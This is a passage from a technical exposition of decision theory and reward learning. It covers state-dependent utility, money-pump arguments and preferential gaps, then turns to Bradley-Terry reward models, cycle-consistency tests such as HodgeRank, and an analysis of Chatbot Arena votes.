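With the second set of numbers, taking the umbrella is still worth 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5, and leaving it is still worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4. Both sets give every act the same expected utility, because expected utility depends only on the product of each state's probability and the utility of the outcome there. Tripling the utilities in rain offsets cutting its probability from 0.6 to 0.2, and halving the utilities in dry weather offsets raising its probability from 0.4 to 0.8.

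Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the general rule. If an analyst divides all utilities in each state s by any positive number γ(s), multiplies that state's probability by γ(s), and then rescales the new probabilities to add up to 1, the preferences stay the same. With a suitable γ, the analyst can give the walker any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1.

Savage's probability is unique only because his theorem is restricted to utility functions that give an outcome the same value in every state. Karni calls this restriction a convention, since no choice between acts could refute it. Savage's postulates require an agent to rank outcomes the same way whatever the weather, but she can do so while caring three times as much about all of them when it rains. Her preferences between acts cannot reveal this difference, because it is only one of scale. For the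 person who needed cash for a taxi, utility had a different shape in each state, which a check of tradeoff consistency could detect.

New information does not by itself distinguish the two descriptions. If a forecast doubles the odds of rain, the probability of 0.6 rises to 0.75 and the probability of 0.2 rises to 1/3. Under both descriptions, taking the umbrella is now worth twice as much as leaving it, so they still predict the same choice.

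An observer can sometimes tell the descriptions apart when a person can influence the state. People can't prevent rain, but they can reduce their risk of a heart attack, and how much trouble they take depends on how much they think it helps and how bad they think a heart attack would be. Karni builds a theory on such choices. A person chooses a diet and exercise regimen together with a bet on her health, such as an insurance policy, possibly after seeing the result of a cholesterol test. Some bets have payoffs that exactly offset how good or bad each state of health is for her. If she holds such a bet, the test result doesn't change how strongly she prefers one regimen to another, because she no longer has a stake in her state of health. An observer can therefore identify these bets from her choices, use them to compare utilities across states, and derive unique probabilities.

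This solution has its own richness condition. She must have preferences over all plans that assign a regimen and a bet to each test result, and the regimens must form a continuum. But the problem it addresses has practical consequences. According to Karni, an insurer who attributes the wrong probabilities to a customer may mispredict her preferences after new information arrives. The insurer might then offer a new policy that she would buy but that removes her incentive to take care.

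### Beliefs that are not probabilities

Zynda (2000) raises a different objection in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. Even if utilities don't depend on the state, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, as long as we change the formula that combines them with utilities.

For example, suppose we measure confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 by setting b(A) = 9·P(A) + 1. The walker's confidence is then 6.4 in rain and 4.6 in dry weather. These add up to 11, although certainty is only 10, so b is not a probability even after rescaling. Now suppose she scores each act by subtracting 1 from each b, multiplying by the utility and adding the results. Taking the umbrella scores 5.4 × 5 + 3.6 × 5 = 45, and leaving it scores 5.4 × 0 + 3.6 × 10 = 36. Each score is nine times the act's expected utility, so this rule always recommends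 the same act as maximising expected utility. Her preferences show that we can describe her as having probabilities, but they don't show that the description is true, unless we already assume that she maximises expected utility.

In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott asks when such alternatives describe different states of mind and when they describe the same one in different notation, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The scale from 1 to 10 seems to differ from P only in notation, since it ranks all events in the same order and we can convert one into the other. With state-dependent utility, the alternatives differ in more than notation. A probability of 0.6 for rain means the walker thinks rain is more likely than dry weather, while 0.2 means she thinks it is less likely, so the two can't both describe her beliefs.

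Some philosophers avoid the question by defining degrees of belief in terms of preferences. On their view, having a probability of 0.6 for rain means having preferences that expected utility represents with that number. Meacham and Weisberg argue that every version of this definition they examine is either inaccurate or uninteresting. For example, people who make Allais's choices violate the axioms, so a strict version of the definition would give them no degrees of belief. Also, someone who thinks rain is unlikely but dreads it would count as thinking it likely.

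Others treat the representation as the interpretation of a person that makes the best sense of her choices, her evidence and what she says, taken together. If the walker has just read a forecast of 20% and often complains about rainy days, the second description is more plausible than the first. This is a better reply, but it relies on the forecast and the complaints, rather than the theorem, to decide between the descriptions.

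Whether Zynda's objection matters depends on what the theorem is used for. Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists rarely distinguish between justifying claims about rational belief and measuring beliefs and desires. To measure the walker's probability, we may assume that she maximises expected utility, just as someone reading a mercury thermometer assumes that mercury expands steadily with heat. But we cannot assume this if we want to prove that her beliefs ought to be probabilities, so we need a separate argument for the axioms.

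### Losing trades

The best-known argument of this kind is the *money pump*. The walker from earlier prefers taking an umbrella to taking nothing, taking nothing to wearing a raincoat, and wearing a raincoat to taking an umbrella. If she starts with an umbrella, she will pay a cent to swap it for a raincoat, another cent to give up the raincoat, and a third to get the umbrella back. She then has what she started with, minus three cents.

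She can avoid this trap by looking ahead. If she knows she will make the last trade, then giving up the raincoat really means ending up with the umbrella again. Since she prefers the raincoat, she stops after the first trade. But a different sequence of offers catches her even if she foresees everything:

1. She can buy the umbrella for a cent or wait.
2. If she waits, she can leave with nothing or wait again.
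3. If she waits again, she can have either the umbrella or the raincoat for free.

At the last stage she would take the raincoat. At the second stage, waiting therefore means getting the raincoat, and she would rather leave with nothing. At the first stage, waiting therefore means getting nothing, so she buys the umbrella for a cent, though she could have had it for free.

The argument that her preferences are irrational has four premises:

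- A fee of one cent is too small to reverse any of her preferences.
- She knows all the offers and correctly predicts her later choices.
- At each stage she chooses according to her preferences among the results she can still reach, regardless of what she has already turned down.
- It is irrational to have preferences that, in some possible situation, would make her pay for something she knew she could keep or get for free.

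One can reject the third premise, because she could decide at the start to wait twice and take the free umbrella, and then stick to the plan. But at the last stage she would have to take the umbrella while preferring the raincoat. One can also doubt the fourth premise, since nobody may ever make her these offers. Defenders answer that the loss only reveals a fault in her preferences, which would be there even if no one exploited them.

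Gustafsson (2022) claims in *Money-Pump Arguments* that compelling money-pump arguments support completeness, transitivity and a strong form of independence, but the case for continuity is weaker.

### Paying for the same tickets

The five-horse bettor's ranking contains no cycle, so a money pump for cancellation conditions has to work differently. Icard (2016), in *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability*, argues for these conditions using dominance, where one option dominates another if it is better in some respect the person cares about and worse in none. Icard proves that a person's preferred acts systematically expose her to dominance exactly when no probability represents her judgments of likelihood.

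The five-horse bettor took a loss of this kind when she paid a cent for each of four gambles that together cancelled out. Each gamble amounts to a swap. For example, she gives up a ticket that pays $1 if a or c wins, plus a cent, for a ticket that pays $1 if d wins.

This argument also has four premises:

- If she finds one event more likely than another, she prefers a $1 ticket on the more likely event.
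- She would still prefer it at some small extra cost.
- If she would make each swap on its own, she would make all of them together.
- It is irrational to pay for a set of tickets that pays exactly as much as the set she already has, whichever horse wins.

The third premise assumes that a ticket's value doesn't depend on which other tickets its owner has. The argument for transitivity needs no such premise, because the walker has only one item at a time. People who make Ellsberg's choices can reject the premise. A bet on red and a bet on "black or yellow" together pay $100 whatever colour is drawn, and so do a bet on black and a bet on "red or yellow". Someone might pay to swap a single bet on black for one on red, but refuse to pay to swap both bets at once, because she sees that the two pairs pay the same. She violates de Finetti's axiom when she compares single bets, but never makes the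 losing trade.

Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, gives a version without money. Someone has to pick one event from each pair, and her goal is for as many of her picks as possible to come true. The bettor would pick the event she finds more likely in each of her four comparisons, and would expect more of her picks to come true than of the events she rejected. But whichever horse wins, the number of picks that come true equals the number of rejected events that come true.

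Snow concludes only that the agent has done this task badly, because other ways of ranking events can be just as reasonable. One can, for example, rank an event by its most plausible state alone. Suppose five states have probabilities of 16/31, 8/31, 4/31, 2/31 and 1/31, and more probable states are more plausible. Then A ranks at least as high as B in plausibility exactly when A is at least as probable as the part of B outside A. To compare two events by probability, one can remove the states they share and compare what remains by plausibility. Since each ranking can be recovered from the other, Snow argues that if one is rational, both are. The instruction to rank events by how credible they are is too vague to single out probability, so one has to specify what the ranking is for.

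### Is completeness a requirement of reason?

Writers on AI safety have used money pumps to argue that any agent whose behaviour doesn't fit expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will avoid such strategies, and that these agents will therefore maximise expected utility. Many cite "coherence theorems" to support the first step. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem establishes it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies. Arguments from bets that guarantee a loss restrict an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that undominated policies maximise expected utility for some probability distribution, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

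Completeness requires more than the ability to choose between two options. It allows indifference but rules out what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever one we add a dollar to. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album also has no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not give her one.

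In the standard money pump against gaps, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and Gustafsson later discussed, the person has the egg and a dollar and can swap them for the album. If she does, she can then swap the album for the egg without the dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she may make both and end up a dollar poorer, but she doesn't have to. Thornley proposes that she follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She would then keep the album, because she likes the egg alone less than the egg with the dollar, which she gave up.

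This policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own choices. To make her do so, it would have to forbid B because she had turned down A, which she prefers to B, and leave her with C, although she prefers B to C. By transitivity, she would also prefer A to C. Everything she could get after turning down A would then be worse than A, so with foresight she would have kept A. The walker with cyclic preferences has no such policy, because any plan that gets her the free umbrella requires her to act against a strict preference.

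A third policy is to swap only for something she strictly prefers. That avoids the pump above but fails if the order changes. Suppose she has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. She would refuse the first swap and miss the extra dollar. To avoid both traps, she has to compare whole plans, reject any that is worse than another available plan, and then stick to her choice.

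Some critics of Thornley's essay objected to the definition of a coherence theorem. They argued that if the term covers any proof that avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour gives an agent some kind of consistency, then there are many coherence theorems. Thornley accepts this, but answers that such theorems don't support the first step of the argument. Another critic argued that an exploiter can swap items across a gap in whichever direction suits him, since an agent with no preference has no reason to object. But an agent who can see that the swaps will lose her a dollar does have a reason to object.

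A more interesting reply is that an agent who remembers her past choices and acts consistently with them will look from the outside as if her preferences were complete. This is partly true, because each option she turns down adds to the choices this policy rules out. But the policy doesn't determine how she ranks the egg and the album, since she may give up the egg today and choose it over a different album tomorrow. The choices it rules out also depend on the order of the offers, so two agents with the same preferences can come to behave differently.

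Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness. A cycle of strict preferences causes trouble even without completeness, as the walker example shows. But transitivity can fail without a cycle, for instance if someone prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. All this weakens the claim that advanced agents must maximise expected utility, but it doesn't show that they will have gaps. An agent with complete preferences needs no policy to protect it from this pump.

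### Several utilities at once

Robert Aumann studied expected utility without completeness in 1962. He gave conditions under which there is still a utility function that assigns a higher expected utility to P than to Q whenever P is preferred to Q. But that function also ranks the pairs that fall into gaps, so one can't recover the preferences from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. If preferences are transitive, independent and continuous, in the sense that they survive in the limit, then

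P ≽ Q exactly when EU(P) ≥ EU(Q) for every u in the set.

A gap arises where members of the set disagree.

For finitely many outcomes, the proof resembles the separation test. A difference P − Q is favourable when P ≽ Q. Independence implies that this depends only on the direction of the difference, not its size. Independence and transitivity imply that the sum of two favourable differences is favourable, and continuity implies that limits of favourable differences are too, so the favourable differences form a closed convex cone. For any difference outside the cone, the closest-point argument gives a utility function that assigns it a negative value and every favourable difference a value of at least zero. The set of utility functions in the representation consists of the functions obtained this way.

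The diner who preferred a coin toss between fish and steak to pasta shows what this allows. Take two of the utility functions from her earlier table:

| | Fish | Pasta | Steak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Second utility | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Both give the toss a value of 1.5 and pasta a value of 1, so she prefers the toss. But they rank fish and pasta differently, and steak and pasta differently, so she can prefer the toss to pasta without preferring either fish or steak to pasta, which no single utility function permits.

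Her other two recorded choices were pasta over a toss between pasta and fish, and pasta over a toss between pasta and steak. The two utilities rank the options in each pair differently. If she had to pick something and took the pasta arbitrarily, her record fits this pair of utilities, although no single utility fits it. If she strictly preferred the pasta, no set of utilities fits the record either, because whenever a set fits a finite record of strict preferences, some single utility fits it too. For each preference, some member of the set gives the preferred lottery a higher value and no member gives it a lower one, so the average of these members is a utility that gives every preferred lottery a higher value.

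The separation test for strict preferences is therefore just as strong without completeness, but what counts as evidence of a strict preference changes. An observer can't infer one from a single pick, and has to check whether the person would still make that pick if the other option were slightly improved.

### Can reason demand more options?

A person can fail to satisfy a richness condition such as P6 without making a mistake. Transitivity concerns how her preferences should fit together, but P6 also requires finely divisible events. If she is betting on a race among five horses and there is no coin to flip, she can't divide the possible outcomes finely enough to satisfy P6.

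Savage's constant acts are even harder to defend as a requirement of reason, since some of them are impossible, such as making a good omelet with a rotten egg. Gaifman and Liu accept that a theory may idealise people's logic and calculation, but they don't extend this to the ability to imagine the impossible.

A weaker requirement is that preferences be *extendable*. There must be some way to add the missing options, and preferences among them, that satisfies the axioms and leaves the existing preferences unchanged, even if the richer set of options doesn't exist. The two Allais choices fail this test, although on their own they violate none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

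The five-horse ranking fails extendability, as the bettor's coin toss showed. According to a result of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg that Snow recounts, every other complete ranking that no probability fits also fails once we add suitable auxiliary events such as coin tosses. If some probability fits a ranking of finitely many events, we can always extend the ranking by adding fair coin tosses independent of the race. Extendability therefore rules out exactly the same complete rankings as the infinite sequence of cancellation conditions.

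Snow doubts that this would have satisfied de Finetti, who knew in 1949 that auxiliary events could rescue his conjecture but did not use them. He wanted to base probability on a person's own judgments, and a fair coin brings in a gambling device whose probabilities seem to come from outside. Snow suggests an extension that needs no coin. The bettor also ranks differences in likelihood, so that "A or B" is at least as likely as "C or D" exactly when A's lead over C is at least as large as D's lead over B. (Here A and B must not overlap, nor C and D.) One can read A's lead over C as a gamble that pays $1 if A happens and costs $1 if C happens. Her four comparisons then imply the following:

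| Comparison | Larger lead | Smaller lead |
|---|---|---|
| ae ≻ cd | a over the impossible event | cd over e |
| acd ≻ be | cd over e | b over a |
| bc ≻ ad | b over a | d over c |
| d ≻ ac | d over c | a over the impossible event |

The four leads form a cycle, so her ranking of them violates transitivity.

Both tests assume that she has opinions about the added options. Suppose she agrees that heads and tails are equally likely whichever horse wins, but won't say whether "d wins and the coin lands heads" is more likely than "a or c wins and the coin lands heads". If she had to rank these two events, she would have to call the first more likely. Otherwise, d winning would be no more likely than a or c winning with either heads or tails, which would contradict d ≻ ac. If she may decline to rank them, de Finetti's axiom and transitivity no longer lead to a contradiction. Extendability therefore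 counts against her ranking only if completeness applies to imagined options as well as real ones. Icard's argument uses tickets on the five horses instead of imagined events, but it works only if she values each ticket without regard to the others she has.

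## When do choice frequencies between pairs fit a single reward score?

The tests in the earlier sections used only the direction of each choice. Repeated comparisons of the same two options also show how often people pick each one. If they pick A over B 99 times in 100, they presumably prefer A more strongly than if they pick it 55 times. Reward models rely on this assumption to place options on a scale instead of only ranking them.

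### The Bradley-Terry formula

If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The odds of choosing A are P(A over B) divided by P(B over A). Write ℓ(A, B) for the natural logarithm of these odds. The formula then becomes

ℓ(A, B) = r(A) − r(B).

When A and B have equal scores, people choose each half the time. If A's score is higher by log 2, about 0.69, people choose A two times in three, and if it is higher by log 9, about 2.20, they choose A nine times in ten.

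For each recorded choice, let x be the prompt (the request given to a language model), y⁺ the response that the person preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the score function that minimises the average of

−log P(y⁺ over y⁻) = log(1 + e^(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))).

A recorded choice adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 90%, 0.69 if the model gave it 50%, and 2.30 if the model gave it 10%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that this loss equals a constant plus a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over pairs according to how often people compared them. So with enough data, minimising the loss finds scores that reproduce the true probabilities exactly, if such scores exist. Otherwise the fit is a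 compromise that gives more weight to the pairs people compared more often.

### Adding up around a loop

The comparison graph has a point for each option and a line between any two options that people have compared. If no option wins all of its comparisons with another, every log-odds is finite. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that, in this case, scores fit the choice frequencies exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of the graph.

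If a score r fits, the log-odds around a loop sum to zero, because r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) cancel. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero and the graph is connected, so that a chain of comparisons joins any two options, we can construct r. We give option A the score 0. For any other option X, we let r(X) be the sum of the log-odds along a chain from X to A. A different chain gives the same sum, because going out along one and back along the other makes a closed loop, whose sum is zero. If people have compared X with Y, we can start the chain from X by stepping to Y, so r(X) = ℓ(X, Y) + r(Y), as the formula requires.

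The only free choice was the score of A, so the scores are unique up to adding a constant to all of them. If the graph is disconnected, each connected piece has its own constant, so differences between scores in different pieces have no meaning.

When people have compared every pair, we need to check only triangles. Pick any option H and set r(X) = ℓ(X, H). For any two other options X and Y, the triangle condition is

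ℓ(X, Y) + ℓ(Y, H) + ℓ(H, X) = 0.

Since ℓ(H, X) = −r(X) and ℓ(Y, H) = r(Y), it follows that ℓ(X, Y) = r(X) − r(Y). The proof uses only triangles that contain H, so it also works when many pairs are missing, as long as people have compared H with everything else.

### Four options and no triangle

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, each with probability 2/3, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. The compared pairs form a square, so there is no triangle to check. But each of the four log-odds around the square is log 2, and they add up to 4 log 2, or about 2.77. No reward scores fit these frequencies, because the sum would have to be zero.

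Any three of the four frequencies fit a single reward score. Without the last one, the scores could be 3 log 2 for A, 2 log 2 for B, log 2 for C and 0 for D. These scores imply odds of 8 to 1 for A over D, but people chose D over A two times in three. In a longer loop of the same kind, any check that leaves out one of the loop's pairs misses the contradiction, so when some pairs have no recorded frequencies, no fixed number of comparisons is always enough.

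Now let people compare A with C, and write t for the log-odds of A over C. The square becomes two triangles. Around A, B and C the sum is 2 log 2 − t, and around A, C and D it is 2 log 2 + t. Together they make 4 log 2 whatever t is, so at least one triangle is inconsistent:

| People choose A over C | Sum around A, B, C | Sum around A, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0 | 4 log 2 |
| 50% of the time | 2 log 2 | 2 log 2 |
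| 20% of the time | 4 log 2 | 0 |

Sums computed from real votes are estimates. If ten people vote on each pair of the square, the sum has a standard error of about 1.3, so even a sum of 2.77 is only about two standard errors from zero.

Triangles that share one option can also reveal inconsistencies in choice frequencies that they would miss in strict choices. Add a fifth option H that people prefer to all the others. If we record only who wins, none of the triangles with H contains a cycle, although the square still does. With log-odds, consistent triangles would require H's lead to increase from A to B, from B to C, from C to D, and from D back to A. That is impossible, so at least one triangle must be inconsistent.

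### Local and global inconsistency

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method, now known as HodgeRank, that measures how much of the disagreement lies in triangles and how much appears only around longer loops. It splits the log-odds of the compared pairs into three parts:

- **A part that scores explain.** The analyst chooses the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds, by least squares, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons.
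- **Inconsistency within triangles.** This part is a combination of flows that each run around a single triangle of compared pairs.
- **Inconsistency only around longer loops.** This part adds up to zero around every triangle but not around some longer loop.

The parts are orthogonal, meaning their squared sizes (with the same weights) add up to the squared size of the original log-odds. An analyst can therefore report the share of the variation each part accounts for.

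In the square, the best scores are all equal, because each option beats one neighbour as strongly as it loses to the other, and the whole record belongs to the third part. If people then also compare A and C, and choose each equally often, the whole record moves to the second part. A flow of log 2 around A, B and C plus a flow of log 2 around A, C and D gives the original square, because the two flows cancel between A and C. The choices on the four original pairs haven't changed, so the label "local" or "global" depends partly on which pairs people compared.

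The third part is zero if the comparison graph has no holes, meaning that every loop breaks up into triangles of compared pairs. This holds for complete graphs and for graphs in which one option has been compared with all the others. The square has a hole, and adding a diagonal fills it. A graph can contain triangles and still have a hole. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six options in which every triangle is consistent but a loop through all six is not.

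They suggest that if most of the inconsistency lies in triangles, the order of closely ranked options may be unreliable while the order of distant ones is sound. Diners' combined preferences may form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all diners prefer the second group to the first. They also note that a graph can be dense even when each person rates very few items. In a Netflix dataset with 99% of individual ratings missing, fewer than 0.22% of film pairs lacked a comparison.

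HodgeRank fits scores by least squares, while reward models use the Bradley-Terry loss. Xing shows that the two methods nearly agree when choices are close to even. In that case, the average loss that no scores can remove is about one eighth of the average squared log-odds in the two inconsistent parts. For the square, this approximation gives 0.060, and the exact value is 0.057.

Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two language models' answers. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 of the 496 possible pairs among 32 models. Connecting 32 models takes 31 pairs, and each of the other 43 pairs adds one independent loop to check. The inconsistent parts made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. When he simulated votes from the best-fitting scores, random variation alone produced 2.5% on average and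 reached 4.2% in fewer than one simulation in a hundred.

A single score per model fits these votes very closely, but not exactly. The misfit is 0.0034 bits per comparison, and sampling noise may explain more than half of it. No single triangle stands out, and when Xing counts ties as half a win for each side, the misfit is no longer significant at the 5% level. The votes also mix many prompts and voters, and pooling different people's votes can create cycles that no individual's preferences contain.

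### How the link sets the spacing

Bradley-Terry treats the log-odds of choosing one response over another as the difference between their scores. The usual justification is that a person judges each response with some random error and picks the one that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the Bradley-Terry formula follows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) also uses this justification. The size of the errors then sets the unit of the score, so a person with the same values but errors half as large would have score differences twice as large.

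A different assumption about errors gives a different *link* between score differences and probabilities. With normally distributed errors, the link is the cumulative normal curve. A linear link makes the score difference proportional to the probability minus one half. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 90% of the time:

| Link | Gap from B to C, relative to the gap from A to B | Predicted frequency of A over C |
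|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 5.4 times as large | 93.1% |
| Normal | 5.1 times as large | 93.8% |
| Linear | 4 times as large | 100% |

If nobody has compared A with C, the graph has no loop and all three links fit perfectly. The spacing between the scores therefore depends on which link we assume, and we cannot test that assumption with the existing votes. If C sometimes beat A, votes between them would soon rule out the linear link, but telling the other two apart would take several thousand votes.

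Some conclusions hold under every link that is strictly increasing and the same for all pairs. If people choose A over B exactly as often as B over C, then B's score is halfway between the scores of A and C. No such link can fit the square, because its four score gaps would all have to be positive, but the gaps around a closed loop must add up to zero.

In 1958 Gérard Debreu turned this idea into an axiom, the *quadruple condition*:

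if P(A over B) ≥ P(C over D), then P(A over C) ≥ P(B over D).

The quadruple condition is necessary because the first inequality means r(A) − r(B) ≥ r(C) − r(D), which rearranges to r(A) − r(C) ≥ r(B) − r(D). Debreu proved that it is also sufficient under a richness condition: if two options beat A with different frequencies, then for every frequency in between, some option beats A exactly that often. The scores then form an interval scale, and the analyst can determine the link from the data instead of assuming it. The method resembles a standard sequence, with equal frequencies marking equal steps in score. If there are only finitely many options, the quadruple condition is not sufficient, and one needs a series of ever longer cancellation conditions, as with rankings of events.

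*Strong stochastic transitivity* is weaker. It requires that if people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. Any increasing link implies this, but the reverse is false. Take these frequencies:

| | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 75% | 90% |
| B | | 55% | 80% |
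| C | | | 60% |

Every set of three options passes. But under a single reward score, the gap between A and C is the AB gap plus the BC gap, and the gap between B and D is the BC gap plus the CD gap. People choose A over B more often than C over D, so they should also choose A over C more often than B over D, but they do not.

Xing argues that the link may differ between pairs even when one person has consistent values. For example, a garbled sentence is easy to notice, while a subtle factual error takes effort to find. In his model, the log-odds equal the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the pair receives. If every pair receives the same attention, the scores are only rescaled, but if attention varies, they can be wrong.

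In one of his examples, A is truly better than B and B is better than C. At the strength he calls moderate, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. All three majorities are correct, but the frequencies violate strong stochastic transitivity, so no common link fits them. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A because it matches each option's total wins. If people compare each pair equally often, A wins an average of 1.20 of its two comparisons and B wins 1.28.

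More votes would not help, because the frequencies alone cannot distinguish a small difference from one that people failed to notice. Response times might help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. The steepness of the link varied sixfold between participants. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, whereas a single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, though, and how well this carries over is an open question.

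### Few comparisons per prompt

Chatbot Arena has a few dozen models and at least 100 votes on each pair that Xing kept. In data for training a reward model, by contrast, most items are unique combinations of a prompt and a response, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out. If people compare two responses to each prompt once, the comparison graph consists of isolated pairs. Giving each response its own score would then be useless. The loss would keep falling as the gap between the winner's and loser's scores grew, so no finite scores would minimise it, and no comparison would connect one pair with another.

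Developers instead train one neural network to score all responses, so what it learns from one pair affects its scores for others. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) shows that shared parameters can determine all the scores even when the comparison graph is disconnected. Suppose a response's score is w₁ times its accuracy plus w₂ times its brevity. On one prompt, people choose the more accurate of two responses 80% of the time when they differ only by one unit of accuracy. On another, people choose the shorter of two responses 60% of the time when they differ only by one unit of brevity. Then w₁ is log 4 and w₂ is log 1.5, and we can score all four responses although no chain of comparisons joins the two pairs.

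The compared pairs must differ in enough independent ways. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes a rank condition of this kind for models that combine individual scores with measured features. If accuracy and brevity always rose by the same amount in the compared pairs, we could recover only the sum of their weights.

Sharing parameters also adds ways for the fit to fail. If responses on a third prompt differ only by one unit of brevity, people must again choose the shorter one 60% of the time. If they choose it 45% of the time, no weights fit, even though the graph has no loops. More generally, if a weighted sum of feature differences is zero, the same weighted sum of log-odds must also be zero. With d features, any contradiction can be found among at most d + 1 pairs, as in the bound for utilities built from features. But a network that learns its own features has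 no small, fixed d, so the bound is little help in practice.

How well a network predicts new comparisons depends on whether they resemble its training comparisons. ResponseRank gives the example of a record that never compares code responses with responses from another domain. Such a record gives no basis for comparing scores across the two domains. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a *connectivity degree*, which is low if two score functions can nearly agree on the compared pairs but differ widely on the responses of interest. When each option has its own score, the connectivity degree reduces to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is.

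They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all of them on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average lead of the preferred response | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

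The first two datasets focus on safety, which may explain why they connect poorly with UltraFeedback's general requests. SHP did better than both despite smaller leads. But four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with much lower connectivity. The test's correct answers also came from another reward model, so accuracy means agreement with that model's scores, which cannot contain cycles.

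A developer can sometimes make the Bradley-Terry formula true by design. Suppose one source writes all the preferred responses to a prompt and another writes all the rejected ones, independently. Let p₊(y) and p₋(y) be the probabilities that the two sources produce response y. The odds that y is the preferred member of a pair with y′ are p₊(y)·p₋(y′) divided by p₊(y′)·p₋(y), so

r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y))

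fits exactly. This score measures how much more typical a response is of the first source, which is a good guide to quality only if quality is the main difference between the sources. Pukdee and colleagues warn that independence fails when, for example, someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

A network can also hide a cycle by failing to distinguish the responses in it. In an example by Dong and colleagues, people choose y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃ and y₃ over y₁, each with probability 2/3, so the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2. A coarse network that uses only one feature, which y₁ and y₃ share, must give those two responses the same score. Averaged over both, people choose them over y₂ half the time, so the data grouped by this feature are consistent. For a finer network that distinguishes all three responses, the data still contain the full cycle.

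Dong and colleagues split the avoidable loss into a part due to merging responses and a part due to inconsistency among the responses the network can distinguish. In experiments on simulated data and on people's preferences for jokes and sushi, a finer representation reduced the loss from merging but increased the loss from inconsistency, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. In the three-response example, however, both networks predict 50% for every pair, so the total is the same. A finer network that preserves all the distinctions of a coarser one can assign the same scores, so it can never do worse with unlimited data and an unrestricted, perfect fit. Any advantage of an intermediate level over a finer one must therefore come from limits on the data, the fitting or the allowed scores.

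## Does a reward learned from pairwise choices measure utility over gambles?

Even if a reward score fits people's choice frequencies perfectly, it may not be a utility in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who derived utilities from choices between gambles. People who label a language model's outputs choose between finished outputs instead. The developer then trains the model to raise its average score, as though the scores were utilities.

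### Two scales with the same ranking

Suppose two reward models score the worst, middle and best of three answers to a prompt. One scores them 0, 1 and 3, and the other scores them 0, 2 and 3, so both rank the answers in the same order. Now suppose a labeller must choose between a system that always gives the middle answer and a system that gives the worst answer half the time and the best answer half the time. The second system's average score is 1.5 under both models, which is higher than the middle answer's score under the first model but lower than its score under the second.

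Ordinary preference data do not contain such choices. The Bradley-Terry model instead infers the spacing from how often people pick each answer:

| Scores | Middle over worst | Best over middle | Best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 0, 2, 3 | 88% | 73% | 95% |

These frequencies distinguish the two scales, but they need not match anyone's attitude to gambles. Suppose the worst answer contains a subtle error, the middle one is correct but clumsy, and the best is correct and well written. People notice clumsy writing more easily than a subtle error, so their choices may yield the scores 0, 1 and 3. A labeller who cares mainly about correctness would want the system that always gives the middle answer, and that preference fits the scores 0, 2 and 3.

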